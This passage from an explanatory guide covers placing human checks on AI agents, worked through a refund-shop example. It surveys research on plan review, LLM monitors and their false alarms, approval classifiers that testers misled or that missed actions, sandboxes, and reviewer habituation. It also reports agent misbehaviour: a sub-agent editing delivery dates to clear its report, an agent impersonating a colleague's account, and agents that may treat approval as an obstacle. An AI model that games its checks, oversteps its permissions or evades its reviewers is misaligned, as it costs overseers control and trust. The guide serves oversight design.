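The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, is a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. Losing the beam usually means losing at least half an hour, so operators have good reason to review a plan before approving it. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the framework their assistant runs on. The assistant writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, including what each step needs and what it will produce. Operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

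Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, describe one such job. A user wanted to move a set of adjustable magnets through their range and back while measuring the beam's size. The plan was to find the right control channels, look up the range each magnet had covered in the past three days, write a script that stayed within it, run the script and plot the results. The assistant took a few minutes to prepare what would have taken several hours by hand. The three-day range is an assumption backed by evidence, because an operator can check it against the machine's records.

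Operators can switch plan approval in Osprey on or off with a short command. At the Advanced Light Source, however, a person must approve every action that writes to the control system. The software can also block settings outside safe limits, whatever the plan contains. The laboratory thus treats plan review as an addition to control over the final action. The refund shop should do the same if it can, by holding payments in a queue.

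According to Du and colleagues, several accelerators now use Osprey, so plan review can fit into demanding technical work. Neither paper on the system reports how many faulty plans operators caught or missed, so its adoption doesn't show how well they review plans.

### The plan is the agent's own account

A reviewer who checks an agent's work by reading its plan is relying on the agent's own account. The agent chooses which assumptions to list and may label a guess as a fact. It can also cite the right paragraph of the policy and still misunderstand it. Even if the plan is correct, later actions may not follow it.

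The same problem arises when the work is finished. The 16 Waypoint plans contained 210 tests of success. Agents could check 161 of these themselves, and they marked all 161 as complete and attached evidence. The other 49 needed human judgement, which nobody provided during the experiment. Du and colleagues recommend not treating an agent's account as authorisation for an action or as proof that the work is complete. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, so reading an agent's reasoning alongside its account is becoming a less dependable check.

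Reading a plan can also make people check the results less carefully. One developer whom Felder and colleagues interviewed barely looked at finished code because the plan had already described it. The manager would make the same mistake if she approved a good plan and then ignored the list of refunds.

She can compare the plan with something the agent didn't write. Once the agent has finished investigating and listed 200 orders, she can pick five at random and look up their firm dates and arrival dates herself. If 60 of the 200 don't qualify, she has about an 84% chance of drawing at least one of them, and with ten orders the chance rises to 97%. A small sample is much less likely to catch rare errors. If 12 customers on the list have already received compensation, five orders give her only a 27% chance of drawing at least one, and even then she wouldn't recognise the problem without asking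 the service desk.

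## Check hand-offs, milestones and changes of plan

Suppose the manager has corrected the refund plan to count from the firm delivery date and allow at most 140 refunds and £1,190. The agent now divides the work among its sub-agents, collects their results and adjusts the plan when something goes wrong. Mistakes here may not show in the plan or in any single payment. The sub-tasks may not cover the whole goal, a hand-off may omit one of the plan's limits, two partial results may not fit together, or the agent may change the method the manager approved without telling her.

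Some gaps come to light only once work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks in which three to five essential facts were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% with just the task description. The researchers deliberately chose gaps that surface during the work, so the drop doesn't indicate how common such gaps are, but it does illustrate why even a careful plan review can't replace later checks.

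Evidence about human checks is thinner for this layer than for the other two. He and colleagues counted how often people repaired faulty plans and replaced wrong actions, and Olson and Sarter tested whether pilots refused bad ones. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of the faulty hand-offs or partial results that reviewers catch. Benchmarks have a similar gap. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that they rarely test whether an agent interrupted at a good time, or whether authority stayed within its limits along a chain of delegation. The case for checking this layer therefore rests more on how agents fail than on proof that people catch the failures.

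### At a hand-off

Before the sub-agents start, the manager should see her request split into requirements, with the sub-task responsible for each. She can then spot any requirement that no sub-task will meet, and any sub-task that meets no requirement and so may be unwanted. In the refund job, "compensate each customer once" could easily have no sub-task. The payment sub-agent avoids paying the same order twice, but nobody compares the list with the service desk's records.

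The order of the sub-tasks matters too. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for programmers who run several coding agents at once. Its planning screen shows which tasks depend on another task's result and which would change the same file, and suggests doing those one after another. On a similar screen, the manager could see that the emails must wait for the bank, while a sub-agent can fetch the service desk's list immediately.

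Software can compare the limits in each hand-off with the approved wording and show her only the differences, so she needn't read every hand-off in full. But she should read the task itself at least once, next to her original request, because a manager agent may have garbled or replaced it, as happened in some of the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied. She doesn't need technical knowledge to notice this. She can then release the hand-off, restore a missing limit, add a sub-task or change the order.

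### At a milestone

A milestone should be a finished result that someone can examine, such as the list of late orders, because "70% complete" gives a reviewer nothing to check. The manager would see each order's firm date and arrival date, the orders the agent left out, and any doubts the sub-agents raised. A person would then at least read those doubts. In 14 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, an agent voiced uncertainty, for instance by writing "please verify", and nobody acted on it.

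She should also check whether the results fit together. Suppose the search found 140 late orders, 12 of those customers are on the service desk's list, and the rules sub-agent approved 140 refunds. The search and the arithmetic may both be correct, but the total should be 128, because the 12 customers on the list should have been excluded. She can accept the result, send it back or stop the job, using criteria she set beforehand, as at a stage gate.

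In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) studied what people do when they can stop at any partial result. Cocoa is a document editor in which a researcher and an agent share a plan, typically for a literature search. The user can assign each step to the agent or keep it, and can run the steps one at a time or all together. The user can also correct a result before the next step uses it and rewrite the remaining steps. Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one task from their own projects and an ordinary chat window with the same agent for another.

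Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than the chat, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3, and about as easy to use. They spent more of the session correcting results (15% compared with 3%) and less of it just reading them (34% compared with 54%). They also rewrote 28 of the 86 steps. But they rated the two systems equally useful. The researchers hadn't planted any errors, and a literature search often has no single right answer, so it's unclear whether the extra correcting caught more mistakes.

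One participant stopped after each step because fixing an early result later would have meant rerunning everything after it. Two others preferred to let the agent continue and correct it afterwards. The refund agent could continue without a check through the search and the calculation, because they take only minutes to repeat, but not through the payments.

In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. When seven of them later used Cocoa for a week on real projects, they kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions and close reading. The manager might similarly assign "decide the unclear cases" to herself in the plan, so the agent has to stop there.

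### When the plan changes

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was, copy it and start a server. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Anyone who looked only at the plan would have seen a sensible step, "ask Alex Turner", still in progress.

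Agents have to adapt, though, and a manager who must approve every reworded database search will soon stop reading the requests. Her approval should lapse only when a change affects something she relied on when she gave it. Suppose the agent has paid 64 of the 128 refunds when it finds a second policy document in a shared folder. Under this policy, customers whose November parcels came more than one day late get a voucher worth 15% of the order price. All five rules below would then apply.

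| Approval lapses when | In the refund job |
|---|---|
| An assumption fails | The plan assumed that a single policy covered all November orders. |
| A new irreversible action appears | The agent proposes to send vouchers to the 64 customers it has already paid. |
| The scope widens | Parcels between one and two days late would add customers the manager never approved. |
| The budget runs out | The next refund would take the total past £1,190. |
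| The method changes | Vouchers would replace bank payments. |

The agent needs more than one stopping rule, because some rules apply too late. It has spent £544, and an average voucher would cost £12.75 instead of £8.50. With only a budget limit, it could send another 50 vouchers before the limit stopped it. The failed assumption is the earliest signal, so the agent should halt all payments as soon as it finds the notice.

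Ordinary software can enforce the rules about scope, budget and new kinds of action. *Agent-Native Applications* describes a "behavioral envelope", a specification that sets in advance what the agents may do and how far they may change the system around them. Software outside the agents enforces it. If the envelope doesn't include issuing vouchers, a request to issue one goes to the manager, however good the agent's reasons are. A failed assumption is harder to detect, because someone has to understand that the two documents conflict.

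At the checkpoint, the manager should see the approved plan beside the proposed one, both documents with their dates and authors, the 64 payments already made, and the 64 that are waiting. The agent shouldn't follow the newer document by default, because its date doesn't show who had the authority to set the policy. Meanwhile, the agent can keep checking arrival dates, which the shop will need under either rule.

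Suppose she recognises the notice as a draft that the shop never adopted. She rejects the change, and her original approval covers the remaining 64 payments. She should record the decision in the plan and remove the draft from the folder, or another sub-agent may find it. If the notice were valid, she would need a new plan that also deals with the customers already paid.

A new plan should include the faulty belief it replaces, because Wang, Wen and colleagues found that agents tend to keep that belief when they replan. Cocoa automatically replaces the later steps when a user makes a major edit. This is convenient in a literature search, but in the refund job the new steps would need their own approval.

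### Reviews that go back to the evidence

All this assumes that somebody notices the change. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds three reviews to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to try to make the agent notice for itself. Codex does the reviews, but it must inspect the evidence before it records a finding. To review a change or a result, it must open the relevant code and records instead of relying on summaries.

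| Review | What triggers it | What the agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The agent has read a plan it intends to carry out | Whether the plan leaves open a choice that could substantially affect the work |
| Adjustment | The agent is about to end its response after a tool failure, a recorded ambiguity or a material change | Whether the change needs further tests, disclosure or the user's approval |
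| Result | The agent is about to end its response after carrying out a plan, recording a limitation, making 10 tool calls or working for 5 minutes | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |

The researchers tried the reviews on five tasks based on documented problems. In one, a program failed and the agent switched to a fallback that handled random numbers differently, which made a comparison between two methods unfair. Without the reviews, Codex mentioned the fallback but not its effect. With them, it found the difference, restored the original procedure and reran the comparison. In another task, a connection to an outside service passed all four checks, but the response came from storage rather than the service.

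With the reviews, Codex raised the key issue in all five tasks. Without them, it never raised the issue in time for the user to decide, although in one task it explained its choice after delivering the result. The researchers ran each task only once with the reviews and once without, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it does.

Refunds would need an earlier review. Codex reviews its adjustments when it is about to end a response, which is early enough for most code and experiments, but by then the refund agent could have sent every voucher. The shop should start the review as soon as the agent makes an adjustment and hold the next payment until someone has resolved it.

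Sun, Yan and colleagues also tested language models as monitors of another agent's work. They collected 100 real coding sessions and cut each one off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor had to identify the disputed decision and cite the evidence. All eight models did better when the researchers grouped each request with the actions and replies that followed, and kept links to the original record. But even the best model cited a correct piece of evidence in only 61% of sessions.

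A monitor can also waste the manager's time. In a separate test, half the coding sessions contained a decision that the user should have heard about. The table gives the results with the grouped evidence.

| Monitor | Flagged when disclosure was needed | Flagged when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, so its high detection rate means little. GLM-5.3 looks better, but real work contains fewer problems than this test did. If 10 jobs in 100 involved such a decision, GLM-5.3 would flag about 5 of those and about 14 of the other 90, so roughly three-quarters of its alerts would be false alarms. Giving the monitors more of the record probably wouldn't fix this. The researchers examined the decisions these three models failed to identify in the main test, and the relevant events had been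 in view every time.

### Scheduled checks and questions from the agent

A check at a fixed point happens even if the agent has not noticed a problem, but it also takes up the manager's time when nothing is wrong. An agent that asks questions can involve the manager exactly when she is needed, but only if it recognises that it has a problem.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often and why Claude Code, its coding agent, stops to ask for input. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request and 11% were to get approval.

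As users gained experience, they interrupted Claude more often, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. They also let Claude act without any manual approval in more sessions, from about 20% to over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that Claude often fails to ask. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something. Claude classified all these reasons itself, and the data come from one product in late 2025 and early 2026. The data also don't show whether users or Claude stopped the work at the right moment, a limit Anthropic acknowledges for Claude's own questions.

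Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues could measure that because they knew where the gaps were. The table shows their results for the database tasks. A task counts as completed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a real gap | Tasks completed with full information | Tasks completed when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 86% | 5% |
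| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 91% | 39% |

On the programming tasks, every model asked about at most 36% of the gaps and completed less than a tenth of the tasks. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) puts the best overall result at around 30%, compared with 80–90% for agents with full information.

The completion rates somewhat understate how well the agents ask questions, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that finds 61% of gaps would find all four in a task with four unrelated gaps about 14% of the time (0.61⁴). All four models now have successors, which may ask better questions. When the researchers trained a smaller model by rewarding well-aimed questions, it asked better ones and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between databases and programming.

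Agents also need to avoid irrelevant questions, which the benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, penalizes. It combines the share of gaps the agent asked about (*R*) with the share of its questions that concerned a real gap (*P*), as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants and help it use its tools better. If the refund agent thinks the two policies are equally likely to apply, the manager's answer removes one bit of uncertainty. If it is 95% sure of the original policy, the answer removes only about 0.29 bits on average. But a 5% chance of wrongly sending the remaining £544 is an expected loss of about £27, which justifies asking the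 manager a question that takes a minute to answer. The agent should consider both how unsure it is and how much a mistake would cost.

For now, the manager shouldn't rely on the agent's questions alone. A fixed check makes sense before the payments, because an agent that fails to ask could do lasting damage there. Software can force a stop when the scope or budget changes, and the agent can ask about anything else. If she doesn't answer, the affected payments should stay on hold.

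### Waiting, lost context and several agents

Each of these stops takes time and attention, even when the manager finds nothing wrong. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents, usually three at a time. Errors and requests for clarification needed the quickest response, but the developers missed these signals most consistently. Some returned to a session to find the agent had been waiting for an answer. One developer couldn't remember what he had told the agent in another window.

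People who leave and come back have to work out what happened while they were away. Participants in the Magentic-UI study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do other things while the agent worked, but one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. When an agent asks a manager a question such as "Which policy applies?", it should therefore attach the two documents, the payments already made and the decision it needs, so that the manager doesn't have to search the record.

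In an experiment, 16 developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with several agents. ParallelPilot gave them the planning screen, a log of each session, and a dashboard that flagged agents needing attention. With it, they completed an average of 5.7 tasks instead of 4.2 and ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tasks also excluded code review, so the extra output doesn't show that people can check the work of more agents.

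The manager can estimate how many agents she can supervise. Suppose each agent needs an answer every 20 minutes, and each answer takes her 3 minutes, including the time to remember what that agent was doing. Five agents would take up 75% of her time. Seven would need 105%, so some of them would always be waiting, and she would be tempted to approve without reading. If clearer questions cut each answer to 2 minutes, seven agents would take up 70%.

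## Approve single actions that cannot be undone

The manager has corrected the plan and checked the list, and the agent still has to pay 128 refunds and send 128 emails. A mistake from here on will lose money or a customer's goodwill, whereas earlier ones wasted a few minutes of the agent's work. Some errors, such as the £850 refund, also first appear at this stage.

### What the reviewer sees and approves

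At an action checkpoint, software outside the agent holds the call and shows it to a person. The screen needs to show the action, its target, its size and the reason for it.

| Part of the request | What the finance clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay a refund to a customer's card. The shop can't recall it once the bank accepts it. |
| Target | One customer, for one order of £85.00 |
| Size | £850.00. The policy gives £8.50. |
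| Reason | Firm date 10 November, arrived 14 November |

The software should take these facts from the call and the shop's own records, because the agent may describe them wrongly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. In tests, the classifier did worse when it also had the explanations and the tool results. A clerk judging a refund needs a reason for it, and two dates from the order record are more useful than the agent's summary.

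The screen should also show what the action will do, whatever form the action takes. If the agent writes a short program that pays 128 refunds and asks to run it, the clerk is approving 128 refunds, even though the request is for a single command.

Approval covers only the call shown on the screen. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient, it has to ask again. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier recognised the danger but accepted a vague request, or an earlier approval of something similar, as permission. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An "always allow" button encourages people to make the same mistake.

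Each refusal should give the agent a reason, so that it can correct the amount and try again. Claude Code turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, which stops the agent from trying variants until one is approved.

### Sort actions by the damage they can do

Few actions need individual approval. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About half the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo most things, and Claude often had little context to judge from. The share is much higher in the refund job, where the 256 payments and emails make up about a quarter of the actions if the job takes 1,000.

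Reversibility alone is a poor guide to which actions need human approval. Nobody can unsend an email with a typo, but the typo does no harm. A shop can correct a wrong price in seconds, but by then a hundred customers may have ordered at that price. The manager should therefore also consider how large the harm could be and whether it would affect people outside the job.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a live company database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. Claude Code sorts actions more simply. It lets the agent read files, and it lets the agent edit project files because version control keeps the old text. Most other actions go to a classifier, which has more than 20 rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, weakening security settings and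 changing shared systems.

The shop could sort its actions like this:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Possible harm | Who else it affects | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the orders | Nothing to undo | Very little | Nobody | Allow |
| Edit the draft refund list | Yes, from a saved version | Little while payments wait | Nobody | Allow |
| Pay a listed refund of up to £50 | Hardly | £50 | One customer | Software compares it with the list |
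| Pay a larger or unlisted refund | Hardly | Hundreds of pounds | One customer | The clerk approves |
| Email a customer | No | A false promise | One customer | Fixed wording; a person reads anything else |
| Change a delivery date | Only if the old date survives | Wrong refunds for months | Everyone who uses the records | Block |

An action also belongs in a riskier class if the agent guessed its target. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computer system and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. That job could have belonged to someone else. Any action the software can't classify should also go to a person.

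### Limits, test environments and undo functions

A spending limit can stop the £850 refund without taking up anyone's attention. With only a £50 limit per payment, an agent could still send £850 as 17 payments, so the shop also needs a limit for each order and one for the whole job. The payment tool has to enforce these limits, and the agent must not be able to change them. Even then, 60 refunds of £8.50 to people whose parcels came on time would each pass the per-payment limit.

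A sandbox is a test environment where an agent's mistakes can't reach anything important. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts, which ask a user to allow an action, by 84%. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write to its own workspace but has no network access by default.

The shop could build a sandbox from a copy of its order database and a payment tool that records payments without sending them. The agent would do the whole job there once, and the £850 refund would show up in the record. After someone has corrected the record, ordinary software should send exactly those payments, because the agent might make different choices if it did the job again.

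Undo functions make an action less final. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, can work in a folder where it can read and write files but not delete them. This only partly protects the files, because the agent could still destroy one by overwriting it with blank text, so the shop would also need to keep old versions. Holding payments in a queue also works, provided the clerk checks the queue.

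Some actions still have to leave the sandbox, and companies increasingly let another model review them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with OpenAI's own use of Codex in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but a reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this mode changes only the reviewer and leaves the agent's limits the same.

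Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate from the working agent because developers optimise that agent to finish its task, so it may treat approval as an obstacle. They also warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that the reviewer cannot see what happens inside the sandbox. Anthropic's classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

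### Replay a failed run with one action changed

An ordinary log can't show whether stopping a particular action would have saved the job. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this in a simulated online shop whose tasks are much like the manager's. In one type of task, an agent must compensate customers for late deliveries. The files include an outdated policy, earlier refunds to deduct, and a memo that changes some of the promised dates.

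The agents in the simulation ran on small models. The researchers collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. They gave each run to 13 leading models and told them that it had failed, but not why. Each model picked one step and a replacement action for it.

Software then restored the simulated shop to its exact state before that step, carried out the new action, and let the original agent continue without help. It did this five times, and another five times with the agent's original action at the same step. The score, called causal repair, is

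share of successes with the new action − share of successes with the original action

The subtraction is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second try by luck. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps without correcting anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

One failed run had 44 steps and ended with a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent continued five times from each rewrite. It succeeded all five times with seven of the rewrites and four times with the other two, compared with one time in five with the original email. A repair's score is the difference in success rate in percentage points, so the seven scored 80 each and the other two scored 60. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42 that had been correct. The agent failed all five times after that change but succeeded three times out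 of five with the original amount, so the attempted repair scored −60.

Average scores ranged from 32 to 51 points, and the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. Scores also varied with when the models chose to act.

| Position of the replaced action | Repairs tried | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the run | 62 | 47 |
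| Second quarter | 50 | 36 |
| Third quarter | 206 | 27 |
| Last quarter, before the final step | 357 | 39 |
| Final step | 117 | 90 |

The manager can't use these figures to decide where to put a check. The models chose the step themselves, so each row covers a different mix of failures. The 90-point figure is the most misleading, because models mostly chose the final step when the work was right except for one missing action at the end.

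Canale and Soulis also forced one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to act at the final step of every run. It scored 28 points, compared with 45 when it could choose the step. In at least 19 of the 62 runs, the agent paid a refund it should not have, and no action at the final step could recover the money.

The best place to fix an error may be a later step than the one where it began. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and is going to pay the wrong amount at step 40. A reviewer could prevent this by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or by correcting the amount at step 40. A check just before payment can therefore correct an early mistake, as long as the reviewer has the information to recognise it.

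### Supervise the agent while it works

In the second part of the experiment, five models supervised 87 runs (the 62 failures and 25 successes) without knowing how they would end. Each run had about 17 irreversible actions, such as issuing a refund, sending an email or declaring the job finished. Before each one, the supervisor saw the run so far and the pending action. It could let the action proceed or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. The researchers deducted five points for every intervention.

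| Supervisor | Net gain per run | Gain in failing runs, before the deduction | False alarms in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 3 |

All five intervened in nearly every failing run, but their interventions saved fewer than half of those runs. The false alarms did almost no damage, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small model that anyone can download, so this kind of supervision may not require an expensive model.

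The net gains would be much smaller in ordinary work, since 71% of these runs were heading for failure. If only 10% were, the same rates would give Gemini 3.8 Flash a net gain of about 4 points per run and GPT-6 Luna about 2.

GPT-6.1 Sol was good at explaining failures but less effective at preventing them. On the same 62 runs, it gained 45 points when it knew the run had failed and 31 when it supervised live. The three other models tested in both roles showed no clear difference between them. Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's live interventions made the agent read a document or an order, and they often came early. The agent then continued alone and could repeat its mistake. A manager who interrupts the refund job to tell the agent to reread the policy takes the same risk if she doesn't check the payments afterwards.

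These results come from one simulated shop, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The agents made mistakes but didn't try to deceive anyone. Above all, the supervisors were language models, which don't get tired by the seventeenth refund, so their scores can't predict how a person would do in the same job.

### How people respond to repeated requests

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, but that doesn't prove they read plans more carefully than permission prompts, because they may have wanted a different design.

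Anthropic gathered better evidence in a controlled study of 1,053 professional testers. During each tester's coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%). The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so the 13.6% may be too low for a manager protecting her own money. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% is between different people. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study when it made the classifier the default, but the gap is very wide even with these limitations.

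People also caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A person who reviews a command after the classifier has approved it therefore adds very little, unless she has information that the classifier lacks.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

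Anthropic says it automated approvals because of these habits and to allow longer stretches of uninterrupted work. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

Reviewers may also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people over seven months as they completed 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents proposed in public software projects. The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths.

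| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains the pattern, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. That link is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers have to explain the changes they ask for but not their approvals. Comments would therefore fall as approvals rose even if everyone read just as carefully.

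Reviewers may also have approved more because the agents' code improved. All the agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the data can't cleanly separate the two.

Teams have few easy ways to spot this change in their own reviewers. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for declining effort in the wording of comments from the same collection of reviews, but half the comments had 11 words or fewer, which is too short for many measures of wording to register a change. The time before a review is also a poor sign. It rose from a median of 3.9 hours to 13.5 in the study by Yu and colleagues, probably because requests waited longer in a queue. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, having a second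 person check long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rate beside the defects found later.

### Should a person approve every action?

Any system that chooses which actions need approval can miss one that does, and then nobody reviews it. When the payment sub-agent changed delivery dates to clear its report, each edit would have looked like routine record-keeping. A person approving every action could at least have asked why a refund job was editing delivery dates. Approving each step also keeps a person familiar with the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation wears down the skills that oversight requires. A manager who sees three requests a month may no longer know what a normal refund looks like.

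Requiring approval for every action would be safer if people kept reading the requests. At ten seconds each, 1,000 approvals would take the manager almost three hours, and most would be for harmless searches. In the wider sample, 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, so she would approve about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one. That is well past the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught only one dangerous command in 20.

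Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can step in when it matters. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its own data isn't the only support for its argument, because OpenAI's users also found ways around their approval prompts.

To address the objection about sorting, the shop can send unfamiliar kinds of action to a person and block actions that no refund job needs, such as changing delivery dates. It can also have someone review a random sample of the actions that went through without approval. The manager could work out a few refunds by hand each month to stay in practice. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give the needs of human overseers the same weight as the agent's abilities, which adding more approval prompts wouldn't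 do.

Even requiring approval only for irreversible actions would produce 256 requests in the refund job. The manager can avoid most of them by approving the final list as 128 separate calls, each with a fixed customer, order and amount. Software then checks each payment against its line on the list before releasing it, and fills in an email whose wording the manager has read once. The clerk sees only refunds above £50 (for orders worth more than £500) and payments held because they don't match the list, such as a 129th refund or an amount changed by a penny.

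## Calculate the placement and test it

The manager could put a check at every layer, but doing them all would take her longer than paying the refunds herself. She can choose among them by estimating what each check is worth.

### The value of one check

The expected value of a single check is

V = *p* × *d* × *L* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the item under review contains an error, *d* is the detection rate, *L* is the loss the shop avoids if the reviewer catches the error, and *c* is the cost of the review. If reviewers correct only some of the errors they notice, *L* shrinks in proportion. *L* also excludes money already spent.

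All the figures in this table are invented. They describe a larger shop that pays in dollars, where a misread policy could cost a lot before anyone noticed. A reviewer's time costs a dollar a minute.

| What the reviewer checks | *p* | *d* | *L* | *c* | Value of one check | Value of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 10% | 50% | $20,000 | $30 | +$970 | +$970 |
| Each of five sub-tasks | 4% | 40% | $3,000 | $15 | +$33 | +$165 |
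| Each of 200 refunds | 1% | 20% | $100 | $1 | −$0.80 | −$160 |
| Only the five largest refunds | 3% | 70% | $2,500 | $3 | +$49.50 | +$247.50 |

Reviewing the plan saves an expected $1,000 (0.10 × 0.50 × $20,000), or $970 after subtracting the $30 review. Checking all 200 refunds loses money. Each refund carries an expected loss of $1 and costs $1 to review, so even a reviewer who caught every error would only break even. But the five largest refunds in that layer are well worth checking, so the manager has to choose which items to check within a layer, as well as which layer to check.

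*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a formula for the share of actions, *a*, that an agent should take without review. The cost per action is

T(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *h* × *a*(1 + β*a*)

where *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β measures how much errors spread when unreviewed actions build on one another. The cheapest share is (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*), if that lies between 0 and 1. In its worked cases, the agent should take 78% of actions alone when the harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% when the harm is 80% of it. Once the harm reaches the review cost, a person should review everything.

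The ordinary refunds are exactly at that point, with *h* and *c* both at $1, so this formula would send all 200 to a person. But it assumes that review removes all the harm. If the reviewer catches 20% of errors, following the formula would cost the shop a net $160.

### What reverses the order

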